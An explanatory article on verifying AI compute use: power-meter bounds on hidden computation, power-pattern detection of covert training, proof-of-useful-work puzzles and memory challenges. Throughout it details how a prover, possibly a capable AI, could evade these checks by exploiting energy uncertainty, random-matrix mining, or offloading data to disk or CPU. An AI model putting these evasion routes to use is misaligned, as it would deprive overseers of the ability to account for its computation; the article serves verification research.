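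These figures roughly fit the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an A100 could perform about 2.2 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the reading rules out only about a quarter of what the chip could have done. The verifier also needs some way to find the minimum energy per operation.

### Why physics alone gives no useful cap

A law of nature would be the best source, because it would hold even for chips the verifier had never seen. The obvious candidate is Landauer's limit. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Computers erase information all the time. For example, the loan network replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0, and the original number can't be recovered from the result.

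If an operation erases 100 bits, it must use at least 2.9 × 10^−19 joules under Landauer's limit. The A100 uses nearly two million times that per operation. At the Landauer minimum, the 864,000 joules in the example would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is more operations than a million A100s could perform in the same hour. Present chips are too far from the limit for a cap based on it to rule out any computation of interest. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of conventional circuits at about six orders of magnitude above the limit.

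The verifier could instead assume that the hidden hardware is as efficient as ordinary chips can ever become. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They added up the least energy a chip could use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the least it could lose to leakage. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the processors of the time, so a verifier who adopted it would have to allow for roughly 200 times more computation from the same energy than those processors could have done. The estimate is very uncertain, since their range for transistor switching alone runs from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

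Ho and colleagues also left out reversible computers, which could in principle do even more computation with the same energy. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in the loan example it would store the −1 along with the 0. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) finds no fundamental lower bound on the heat released by reversible logic gates. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) states that reversible programs avoid the limit only if they run on "adiabatic" circuits, which are designed to recover energy.

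As Thornton explains, a conventional circuit charges a wire from a fixed supply voltage and later discharges it to ground, which wastes the same energy however slowly it happens. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually, so most of the charge flows back to the supply. Taking ten times as long over each change cuts the energy it loses to about a tenth, but the circuit then runs at a tenth of the speed. Leakage also adds up over time, so slowing a real circuit further eventually stops saving energy.

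About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, but the energy savings so far are modest. In August 2025, a test chip called Ice River, from the London startup Vaire Computing, used about 30% less energy than a standard processor, according to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. Loss (2026) notes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that each element of an adiabatic CMOS circuit still moves thousands of times the thermal energy that sets the scale of Landauer's limit. Ice River would nevertheless make an auditor's work harder because, as Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports, the power supply that recovers the energy sits on the chip itself. A meter outside the chip would therefore register only the energy the chip lost, not the energy it reused.

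For now, steady efficiency gains in ordinary chips matter more than reversible chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, or roughly tenfold in five years. A verifier who relied on a five-year-old figure could overlook nine-tenths of the possible computation. The verifier also has to know what equipment is drawing the power. A load of 130 megawatts could power about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the size of a load doesn't by itself identify a site as an AI facility. An energy cap therefore requires an inventory of the chips and energy measurements from chips of the same model.

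### Why one reading fits many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a meter reading leaves possible when the verifier does know the chip. They start from a simple model of its power:

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead power the machine draws even when it computes nothing, for example through leakage and cooling.

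The verifier sees only P. Suppose P is 200 watts above the overhead. If each operation uses 2 pJ, the machine is performing 10^14 operations per second. If each uses 1 pJ, it is performing twice as many. Both workloads give the same reading, so a more accurate meter wouldn't help the verifier tell them apart.

The energy per operation varies because the chip's circuits do different amounts of switching for different work. Kimpson and colleagues measured three of the causes on an A100 and took a fourth from general knowledge of chips:

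| What changes the energy per operation | Reason | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Values in the data | Bits that stay the same from one operation to the next use little energy | 1.88 |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |
| Where the data are stored | Fetching data from further away charges longer wires | 1.04 |

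The last factor is small because the test program reused each number many times after fetching it. A program that fetched fresh data for every operation would probably show a much larger effect. Ho and colleagues list about 5 pJ for reading one bit from main memory and about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation.

Clock speed isn't in the table because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in proportion, which leaves the energy per operation unchanged. However, a faster clock requires a higher voltage, which does change the energy per operation. The prover controls all of these factors, and a power meter doesn't measure them.

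### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work ran. The verifier would have to establish this separately, for instance by re-running samples of the declared work. They then ask how many more operations the prover could have performed without making the reading suspicious.

Energy sets one limit. Let C_dec be the number of declared operations, and suppose that an honest run of them could use anywhere from r_lo to r_hi joules per operation. The verifier doesn't know which, so it can raise an alarm only when the total exceeds what the most expensive honest run would have used. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference could have gone into hidden operations. The overhead leaves a similar gap, because the verifier knows only that its energy lies within a range of width ΔE₀. If each hidden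 operation uses at least r_cov joules, the number of hidden operations, C_cov, satisfies

C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

To compare machines of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide by the machine's capacity, C_max. This is the number of operations that the machine could perform in the same period at its published peak speed, F_max, in the declared number format. They write β for the bound on hidden work as a fraction of that capacity, and h for the declared work as a fraction of it. The energy limit then becomes a straight line:

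β ≤ sh + b

The slope s is (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov, the uncertainty about the energy used by a declared operation divided by the least energy a hidden operation could use. The energy that the verifier cannot account for therefore grows with the amount of work the prover declares. The constant b is ΔP₀ / (r_cov × F_max), where ΔP₀ is the range of the overhead in watts.

Time sets the other limit. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, so let γ be the peak speed in the hidden format divided by the peak speed in the declared one. The capacity limit is

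β ≤ γ(1 − h)

This limit falls as the prover declares more. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the verifier can go by the lower one. The prover chooses how much to declare, however, and the verifier has to plan for the choice that leaves the most room. That is where the rising line meets the falling one, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), provided that b is smaller than γ. Substituting this into either limit gives the worst case:

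β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

If β* is 0.1, hidden operations equal to a tenth of what the machine could have performed in the declared format could go undetected by the energy reading. β* can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format, in which the machine can perform more operations than in the declared one.

### Measuring the numbers on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues then measured the quantities in the formula on one A100, reading the energy from a counter built into the chip.

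To measure the energy used by declared work, they multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data and data location. Each measurement lasted about 1.5 seconds. Across all the formats, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25. In the 16-bit format common in AI, it ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. They used this narrower range, assuming that the verifier has confirmed the declared format while checking that the work ran.

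To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power in five idle states, including before it had loaded any program and just after a heavy job. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. They widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error, which gave 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts.

The researchers used a different design to measure the energy of hidden work. They ran the same declared job in a fixed ten-second period each time and added six different amounts of extra work. The slope of energy against extra operations gives the energy used by one more operation. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have included a share of the idle power, which the chip draws whether or not any hidden work runs. The slope was 0.53 pJ per operation in 8-bit arithmetic, and the researchers used the lower end of the statistical margin, 0.51 pJ, so as not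 to underestimate how much hidden work the prover could do.

The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit one, so γ is 2. The other two quantities are:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

The worst case is therefore 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, and it occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity.

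The same result can be calculated in joules. In ten seconds the chip could perform 3.12 × 10^15 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and the prover declares 42% of that. An uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per declared operation comes to about 1,430 joules, and the overhead adds 412. The total of about 1,840 joules is enough for 3.6 × 10^15 hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each, about 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work leaves 5.8 seconds, which is just long enough to perform the hidden operations in 8-bit arithmetic.

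The worst-case bound falls to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, because each hidden operation then uses at least 0.76 pJ and runs no faster than a declared one. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the concern is a secretly trained frontier model, because they don't think 8-bit training is a workable way to produce one.

### Why a fully occupied machine leaves no room

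With the A100's numbers, the two limits change as follows when the prover declares more work:

| Declared work (share of capacity) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 42% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

When the declared work fills the machine, hidden operations would have no time to run, so the bound on them is zero. This is why some proposals call for deliberately filling a machine's spare time with work that the verifier can check. The bound comes from time rather than energy. The energy meter is least informative in this case, because its reading alone would allow for hidden operations exceeding twice the machine's capacity.

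It is harder to establish that a chip is "full" than the table suggests, because real programs seldom reach the published peak speed. The researchers' own 16-bit test program reached 247 trillion operations per second, or 79% of that peak. A chip running this program without a break would have no free time, but a verifier using the published figures would still have to allow for hidden work equal to 0.42 of its capacity. Using the speeds that the researchers achieved in both formats lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91. The lower figure is safe to use only if the prover has no faster programs than theirs.

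### How much hidden work passed the meter

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and each hidden operation all use as little energy as possible. These three minimums may not be achievable together, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested what a real chip could do. On a second A100, they compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work. One run was honest but used data that takes more energy to process, while the other used data that takes less and also performed hidden operations. The hidden work passed if the second run's energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average of the honest runs.

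When declared work was 10% of the chip's capacity, hidden work equal to 19% of capacity passed. With 15% declared, 29% passed, and with 21.6% declared, 41% passed, close to twice the declared work. In the last case, the repeat that used the most energy stayed below the threshold by less than 1% of the honest energy. The formula gives an upper bound on hidden work of 72% of capacity at that level of declared work. The most that a prover free to choose how much to declare could hide from such a meter is therefore between 41% and 116% of the chip's capacity.

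These numbers include all operations, useful or not. The hidden operations in this test used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. When the researchers measured parts of a real language model, each operation used about five times as much. The energy that supported 0.41 of a machine's computation in the test would therefore have supported less than 0.1 of a machine's computation on a model like that. The test proves that the meter leaves a large gap, but not that a prover could fit a large model into it.

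### What further knowledge would add

A verifier who knows more than the meter reading can narrow the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues add three pieces of knowledge in turn, each on top of those before it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Uncertainty per declared operation | Least energy per hidden operation | Overhead range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.09 pJ | 0.51 pJ | 41.2 W | 1.16 |
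| Also, what the declared work costs, from re-running it | 0.05 pJ | 0.51 pJ | 41.2 W | 0.34 |
| Also, that hidden work resembles the tested language-model layers | 0.05 pJ | 2.53 pJ | 41.2 W | 0.071 |
| Also, that the chip was in use throughout | 0.05 pJ | 2.53 pJ | 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Over a year, 0.059 of a machine's capacity is about three weeks of continuous running, and 0.34 is about four months. Whether a verifier could reach either figure depends on the conditions.

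#### Re-running the declared work at a known clock speed

The bound drops to 0.34 because the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips with the prover's data and measures the energy, so it no longer has to guess whether processing that data takes a little energy or a lot. This works only if the prover's chips use nearly the same energy as the verifier's. Three more A100s used within 2–3% of the energy the first one used, and the researchers assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, a few per cent of the energy an operation uses. They didn't test chips of different models or with different firmware or cooling. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, the bound would be 0.54.

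The bigger obstacle is that the verifier measures energy at its own clock speed, while the prover's chips may have run at another speed and therefore at another voltage. If supply voltages vary by 10% either way, the energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5, which is much more than the difference between chips. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would then stay at about 1, so the verifier would learn almost nothing new about hidden computation by re-running the work.

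They see three possible ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the electromagnetic waves the circuits give off. None is ready to deploy, so 0.34 and the two lower figures apply to audits that nobody can carry out yet.

The figure of 1.16 may also be too low because the researchers couldn't set the clock speed on their computing platform. The clock speed stayed within 3% of one value while they measured declared work, so they didn't measure how the energy per operation changes with voltage. A prover who controls the clock could vary that energy over a wider range. If the uncertainty per declared operation were 2 pJ instead of 1.09, for example, the formula would give about 1.4. The result can't exceed γ, which is 2 here, because hidden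 work can't exceed what the chip can do in the time available.

#### Assuming what the hidden work is

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the prover wants its hidden work to compute something useful. The figure of 0.51 pJ is for multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. To find a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, and ran it on real text in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation used 2.54 pJ in one arrangement they tried and 3.21 pJ in the other. If hidden work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation, the same unexplained energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

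Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that two arrangements of one layer can't establish the least energy needed for useful computation in general. The figure might suit a verifier worried about someone secretly running an ordinary language model. It is much less reassuring if the prover is a capable AI that can choose or invent its own programs, because the verifier then has little basis for predicting what the hidden work would look like.

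#### Narrowing the overhead

The last reduction is small but better justified. The lowest idle reading came from a chip that had not yet loaded any program. A chip doing declared and hidden work for the whole period can't be in that state, so the verifier can exclude readings taken in it. The range of the overhead then shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, and the bound falls to 0.059.

Overhead still makes up about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure it with a trusted on-site sensor, only the meter's error of about 8.5 watts would be left, and the bound would be 0.030. The verifier would still have to know the clock speed and the nature of the hidden work.

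### From one chip to a working meter

All the numbers come from one GPU model in one cluster with one driver version. The formula applies to other hardware, but an auditor would have to repeat the measurements for every kind of chip on the site. If a chip's fastest number format were more than twice as fast as the declared one, γ would be larger and, all else equal, so would the bound.

The researchers also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, which an auditor who distrusts the prover could not rely on. The manufacturer publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, so they used the 5% tolerance documented for much older chips. An auditor's meter would sit on the power cable and would also register the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty about the overhead. An extra 20 watts of uncertainty per chip, for example, would raise the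 lowest bound from 0.059 to 0.084.

There is no bound yet for a whole facility. Its chips share power and cooling, and the prover decides how to spread the declared work among them. Suppose one of two identical A100s is fully occupied with declared work and the other is idle. If each has its own meter, the formula allows hidden work of 0.26 of a chip, all of it on the idle one. If they share a meter, the busy chip's unexplained energy could power work on the idle one, and the allowance rises to 2, the idle chip's full capacity in 8-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues leave the general case open.

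The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that an ammeter alone can expose hidden computation. Hidden work uses extra energy, as the LessWrong developer supposed, but the verifier can't identify the excess without knowing fairly precisely how much energy the declared work should have used. A meter is better at detecting a very large excess. In the developer's example, a prover searching for a deceptive answer uses a million times the declared computation, which a meter would detect if the search ran on the metered machines.

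### What the pattern of power use reveals

The bound uses only the total energy, but a meter that takes several readings per second also records how the power rises and falls. These changes are of little use for estimating how many operations ran, but more useful for identifying the kind of work. When many GPUs train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with each cycle, whereas that of a service answering users' requests has no such regular pattern.

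Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs that were declared as inference (running a finished model), with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. However, the power readings were simulated, and the method detects any load with a regular rhythm, even if it is not training.

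In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single H200 GPU and recorded the current during permitted work, which was inference and idling. A detector then flagged whatever differed from these recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. The model in these tests was small, with 168 million weights, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

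In both studies the declared work is inference, which is easy to distinguish from training. Detection would be harder if an operator openly trained one model and secretly trained another. The current probe also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work, and the verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if the operator runs training during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would not notice the failure during ordinary operation.

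## Occupying spare capacity with proof of work and memory challenges

A fully occupied machine has no time for hidden computation, so the verifier can ask the prover to fill any spare capacity with tasks that are easy to check. Proof of work takes up the processor's time, and memory challenges take up the space where a hidden program would keep its data.

### Measuring computation with puzzles

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed proof of work in 1992 to discourage spam. A sender would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email, which is a small burden for one message but a large one for a million. In 1997 Adam Back built a simple version, Hashcash, from a hash function. The verifier sends a random string, and the prover looks for a second string such that the hash of the two together starts with a set number of zeros. The output of a good hash function is unpredictable, so the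 prover can only try one string after another. If the hash has to start with 20 zero bits, the prover needs 2^20 hashes on average, or about a million, and the verifier needs one to check the answer.

Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle to decide who adds the next block of transactions to its public ledger. Participants, called miners, look for a block whose hash, read as a number, is below a target. The network adjusts the target so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes. The target corresponds to a "difficulty", and finding a solution takes on average the difficulty times 2^32 hashes.

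For example, Bitcoin's difficulty first passed 100 trillion in late 2024. At that level, one solution takes about 4.3 × 10^23 hashes. Even at 10 joules per trillion hashes, slightly better than the best machine on sale at the time, a solution would take at least 4.3 × 10^12 joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. At one solution every ten minutes, the miners must have drawn at least 7 gigawatts in total.

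A single solution is weak evidence of how much work a prover did, because the prover may have been lucky. About one time in a hundred, a prover finds a solution with less than a hundredth of the expected work. Many easy puzzles therefore give a better estimate than one hard one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the total time a prover takes to solve several puzzles in a row. Suppose a prover working at the required speed needs one minute per puzzle on average. To pass such a prover 95% of the time, the verifier must allow 27.9 minutes for 20 puzzles. A prover that uses only half of the required capacity still passes about 7% of the time with 20 puzzles, but almost never with 100.

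Each puzzle has to include a fresh random string, since otherwise the prover could solve puzzles in advance and submit the answers while its machines did something else.

### Why the puzzle must compete with the hidden work

Proof of work gives a lower bound on computation, because the solutions show that somebody performed at least roughly a certain number of hashes, but they don't limit what else the prover computed. In the thought experiment about an AI in a room rigged to explode, the verifier tries to get an upper bound on this other computation by requiring solutions that match the metered energy. This works only if the verifier knows how efficient the AI's hardware is. Suppose the meter records one kilowatt-hour, and the solutions would have taken 0.9 kilowatt-hours on the best chips the verifier knows of. If the AI's chips are twice as efficient, the solutions took only 0.45 kilowatt-hours,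 and more than half of the energy was available for hidden work.

The verifier can instead compare the work the puzzles require with the machine's capacity. If a chip can perform at most 1,000 units of some operation in an hour, and the puzzles took 900 of them, at most 100 remain. But the puzzles have to use the same scarce resource as the work the verifier wants to exclude. Bitcoin's puzzle is a poor choice for an AI data centre. GPUs perform most of a neural network's arithmetic in tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication, and hashing leaves them idle. The prover could also buy a machine designed for Bitcoin, which calculates thousands of times as many hashes per second as a GPU, and use it to answer for a whole hall of GPUs.

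A puzzle made of matrix multiplications avoids the mismatch. Using multiplications the prover needed anyway would be better still, because an honest prover would then lose little by taking part.

### Turning wanted multiplications into proof of work

Dwork and Naor already hoped that solving the puzzle could serve some further purpose. One could simply run a useful job and a separate puzzle side by side, but a prover could then skip the job and solve only the puzzle. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, get the puzzle out of the job itself. The prover chooses two matrices, A and B, and proceeds as follows:

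1. It hashes A and B together with a fresh random challenge.
2. It uses the result to generate two matrices of random-looking noise, E and F.
3. It multiplies A + E by B + F in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target counts as a proof of work.
4. It subtracts the effect of the noise to recover the product it wanted, AB.

The loan network's first multiplication shows how the noise comes off again. With small noise matrices, the steps look like this:

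```
E     = | 1  1 |    F     = | 2  1 |
        | 2  2 |            | 2  1 |

A + E = | 3  2 |    B + F = | 3  4 |    product = | 17  16 |
        | 3  1 |            | 4  2 |              | 13  14 |
```

The noise adds AF + E(B + F), whose rows are (13, 9) and (14, 12). Subtracting it leaves the rows (4, 7) and (−1, 2), the same result as before.

The prover can't do the noisy multiplication in advance because the noise depends on the challenge. The noise also depends on A and B, so the prover can't see it first and then pick matrices that cancel it.

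#### Why the noise has a simple structure

If E and F were completely random, removing their effect would take two more full multiplications, so an honest prover would do three multiplications while a prover that didn't care about the result would do one. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build each noise matrix by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. In the example, both rows of E are multiples of (1, 1), so the prover can handle E as two short lists of numbers. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices and noise of rank 64 (the tall matrix has 64 columns), adding and removing the noise takes about six thin multiplications, which together use around 4% as many operations as the main one.

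However, a prover could exploit this simple structure by choosing matrices A and B that contain only zeros. The noisy product would then be just E times F, which is easy to calculate because both are thin. If the proof depended only on the final product, this prover could produce a valid proof with very little computation.

For this reason, the prover hashes the running totals rather than the final product. In the example, the 17 is 3×3 + 2×4, so its running totals are 9 and 17. With large matrices, the prover works on square blocks whose width equals the rank of the noise. Each step multiplies two blocks, and each block on its own looks completely random even when A and B are zero. A 10,000 × 10,000 multiplication has millions of these steps, and each gives the prover another chance of a winning hash.

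#### What nobody has proved

Each block looks random on its own, but the blocks are related because they all come from the same thin noise matrices. Someone may find a way to use those relations to calculate all the running totals with much less work. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that no such method exists. They checked several known fast algorithms, and none gave a cheater a significant advantage, but the conjecture is new and researchers have had little time to attack it.

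The formal definition of security also lets a cheat do better than an honest prover by some constant factor. Theorists often ignore constant factors, but they matter to an auditor accounting for a machine's capacity. If a cheat could produce the same proofs with half the work, half of the machine would be free for other computation. The developers conjecture that no significant advantage is possible, which is the stronger claim an audit would need.

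In a revised version of *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) measured the overhead on matrices of the sizes used in two large language models. Their program took 7.8% to 34.3% longer than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, running with 8-bit integers. The overhead was lowest for the largest multiplication, which took 28.25 milliseconds instead of 26.21.

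A prover that multiplies throwaway matrices can skip the noise-removal stage, which took about 8% to 14% of the time in the tests. This could free up to that share of the machine's capacity. A prover with a faster program than the published one would free more. The verifier therefore has to estimate how quickly the best possible program could produce the proofs, just as it had to allow for efficient hidden operations when it interpreted the power meter.

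Like Freivalds' check, the method needs exact arithmetic. Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem, so most training would need a different number format before its multiplications could count as proof of work.

### What Pearl's network shows

The mining site Hashrate Index reports that Pearl, a cryptocurrency that uses this method, launched on 27 April 2026 (Philpot, 2026). Together AI (2026), which rents out AI computing, presented Pearl as a way to earn coins from AI workloads and offered a discounted language model alongside it.

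Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, examined what the miners were computing. He wrote a mining program that multiplied random matrices and ran no AI model. The network's software accepted all 20 of its proofs in a local test at reduced difficulty, and a mining pool later accepted 44 of its results at full difficulty. The protocol allows this by design, since miners may choose any matrices. The checks cover the range of the numbers and the correctness of the multiplication, but not where the matrices came from.

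The most popular mining program seems to take full advantage of this. Basu searched it for text that AI software normally contains and found none. The program used only about 3 gigabytes of GPU memory while running, less than he would expect from a language model with matrices of that size. He concedes that the search isn't conclusive, because a developer can remove or disguise the text.

Checking the statistics of the matrices wouldn't help much. A simple test could distinguish the miners' evenly spread random numbers from a real model's weights, which cluster around zero. But a miner can just as easily draw random numbers from a bell curve, and Basu found that these came close enough to real weights to pass a simple test.

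His results are bad news for anyone who bought the coin because it supports useful AI. They matter less to a verifier that wants to keep a machine occupied, since multiplying random matrices occupies the tensor cores just as well as running a model. But the verifier can't count the proofs as evidence that a declared model ran, so it still needs to check the declared work separately.

Pearl also shows how much an energy estimate depends on the assumed hardware. Basu equated the network's total speed to about 320,000 RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, which at 350 watts each would draw 112 megawatts. He rates an H100 at 500 to 700 trillion of Pearl's hashes per second. At 600 trillion, 40,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each could match the network's speed with 28 megawatts. A verifier who had only the proofs could not safely conclude that the network drew more than 28 megawatts.

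The proofs also don't identify the machine that produced them. Basu's program worked on NVIDIA and AMD chips, and a CPU version worked too, though thousands of times more slowly. A prover with undeclared GPUs elsewhere could use them to answer the puzzles while the audited GPUs ran a hidden computation.

#### Using a whole model as the puzzle

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes tying proof of work to a particular public model. Miners would answer users' queries with that model, and an answer would win if its hash fell below a target. Each query would use fresh randomness so that miners couldn't prepare easy queries and their answers beforehand. Miners would also have to supply zero-knowledge proofs that they ran the model correctly. For language models, producing such proofs has so far taken hundreds of times as much computation as running the model.

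The scheme needs a model for which earlier computation gives no shortcut once the randomness changes. Wong and colleagues argue mathematically that many image generators have this property. For language models, they have only experiments on GPT-2, a small, old model. When they added slight noise to its input, the intermediate values always changed, and more than 99% of the answers differed after five tokens. However, a shortcut could still exist even if the values differ. The property also concerns the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence, so it sets a minimum time for a prover to answer but not a minimum amount of total work.

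### Filling the memory

A large model's weights take up many gigabytes, and a chip can't use them efficiently unless they are in its own fast memory. A verifier can therefore hinder a hidden model by filling that memory with other data.

In the simplest memory challenge, the verifier sends the prover enough random data to fill 99% of its memory. At the end of the period, the verifier asks for the data back and compares it with its own copy. The prover can't compress random data, so it has to keep all of it, which leaves only 1% of its memory free.

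Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik suggested much the same exchange in 2010 for small devices such as sensors, calling it "proof of secure erasure". If a device returns random data that fill its whole memory, its previous contents must be gone, including any malicious software. An auditor could use this to clear a chip between two jobs. The method requires that the device can't send its old contents or the random data to another machine during the exchange. The proof also covers only that moment, whereas a memory challenge is meant to keep the memory full for a whole period.

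The simple version is slow for an H100, which has 100 gigabytes of memory to the nearest power of ten. If the verifier's connection carries 0.1 gigabytes per second, filling the memory takes about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Returning the data takes another 17 minutes.

The memory challenge is also easy to evade on a real computer, because the prover can move the random data to disk. At about 10 gigabytes per second, the move takes ten seconds. The prover can then use the GPU for hours and restore the data shortly before the verifier asks for it.

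Even without a disk, a program can use memory that is already full if it restores the contents afterwards, for example by adding a number to a stored value and later subtracting it. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation because the memory, like a catalyst, ends up unchanged. It probably doesn't help much with running a large model, but it means that the challenge can't strictly limit the prover to what fits in the free 1%.

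### Asking often, against the clock

A timed version needs far less data from the verifier and makes it harder to move the contents elsewhere:

1. The verifier sends a random seed of 100 bits.
2. The prover expands the seed into a table that fills 99% of its memory. Each part of the table takes a long chain of hashes to calculate, so the prover can't rebuild a missing part quickly.
3. At frequent intervals, the verifier sends another 100-bit seed, which the prover expands by a fast method into a query as long as the table.
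4. The prover counts the places where the table and the query both contain a 1, and answers 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.
5. The verifier raises an alarm if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest prover needs.

For a table of 10110010 and a query of 11010110, three places contain a 1 in both. Three is odd, so the answer is 1. If the prover has lost any part of the table that the query uses, it can only guess, with a half chance of being right. The chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is about one in a million. The audit's designer can make the table slow enough to compute that rebuilding even a small share of it takes ten times as long as an honest answer. The verifier can check the answers later at its own pace, or ask for a short proof that they are right.

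#### Moving the table to a disk

The prover might keep part of the table on a disk and fetch it for each query. The memory this frees is limited by how much data the disk can deliver before the deadline. An H100 reads its memory at roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it can go through the table in about 0.03 seconds. If this were the only work, the deadline would be about 0.06 seconds. The disk could deliver 0.6 gigabytes in that time, so the prover could free less than 1% of its memory. However, the prover also has to calculate the query from its seed. If that made an honest answer ten times slower, the deadline would be ten times longer, and the prover could keep 6 gigabytes on the disk.

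#### Moving the calculation to another processor

A better trick for the prover is to leave part of the table in main memory and let the CPU handle that part of the query. The CPU then sends the GPU a single bit instead of gigabytes of data. To prevent this, the query has to be something a GPU does much faster than a CPU. Counting matches is a poor choice because it involves little arithmetic for each number read. Matrix multiplication would be better, but the sketch of this protocol doesn't include a version that uses it or test the existing version on an H100.

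Even a perfect memory challenge leaves some memory free, and one per cent of 100 gigabytes is enough for a model with a billion 8-bit weights. A prover could also run a larger model by loading a few of its weights at a time from disk. At 10 gigabytes per second, each pass through a 100-gigabyte model would take ten seconds, which is slow for a single answer but matters less if the prover processes thousands of texts together. Frequent challenge queries make this harder because answering them takes up the GPU's time as well as its memory.

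### Keeping the memory full during real work

The challenges so far show that a chip is doing nothing besides the challenge, so they are of limited use to an operator who wants to run a declared model. The model's weights take up memory, but they don't guarantee that the memory is full, because the verifier may know them or the prover may be able to compress them.

In principle, the verifier could scramble the memory's contents with a secret key so that they look random to the prover. It would then give the prover a program that unscrambles a small block, performs one step of the permitted computation, and scrambles the result. The program would have to be obfuscated so that the prover could run it but couldn't find the key inside it. The prover would carry out the declared work but couldn't read its own data or compress it to make room for anything else. At the end, it would return the contents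 with a proof that it had followed the program.

Known methods for obfuscating arbitrary programs would slow the computation enormously. The claim that this scheme keeps the memory full is a conjecture, and its author considers the argument for it informal and quite possibly wrong. It is also unclear what the scheme should guarantee. A rule that the prover may learn only the permitted result would forbid running an ordinary language model openly, because whoever runs it also sees the values in its middle layers.

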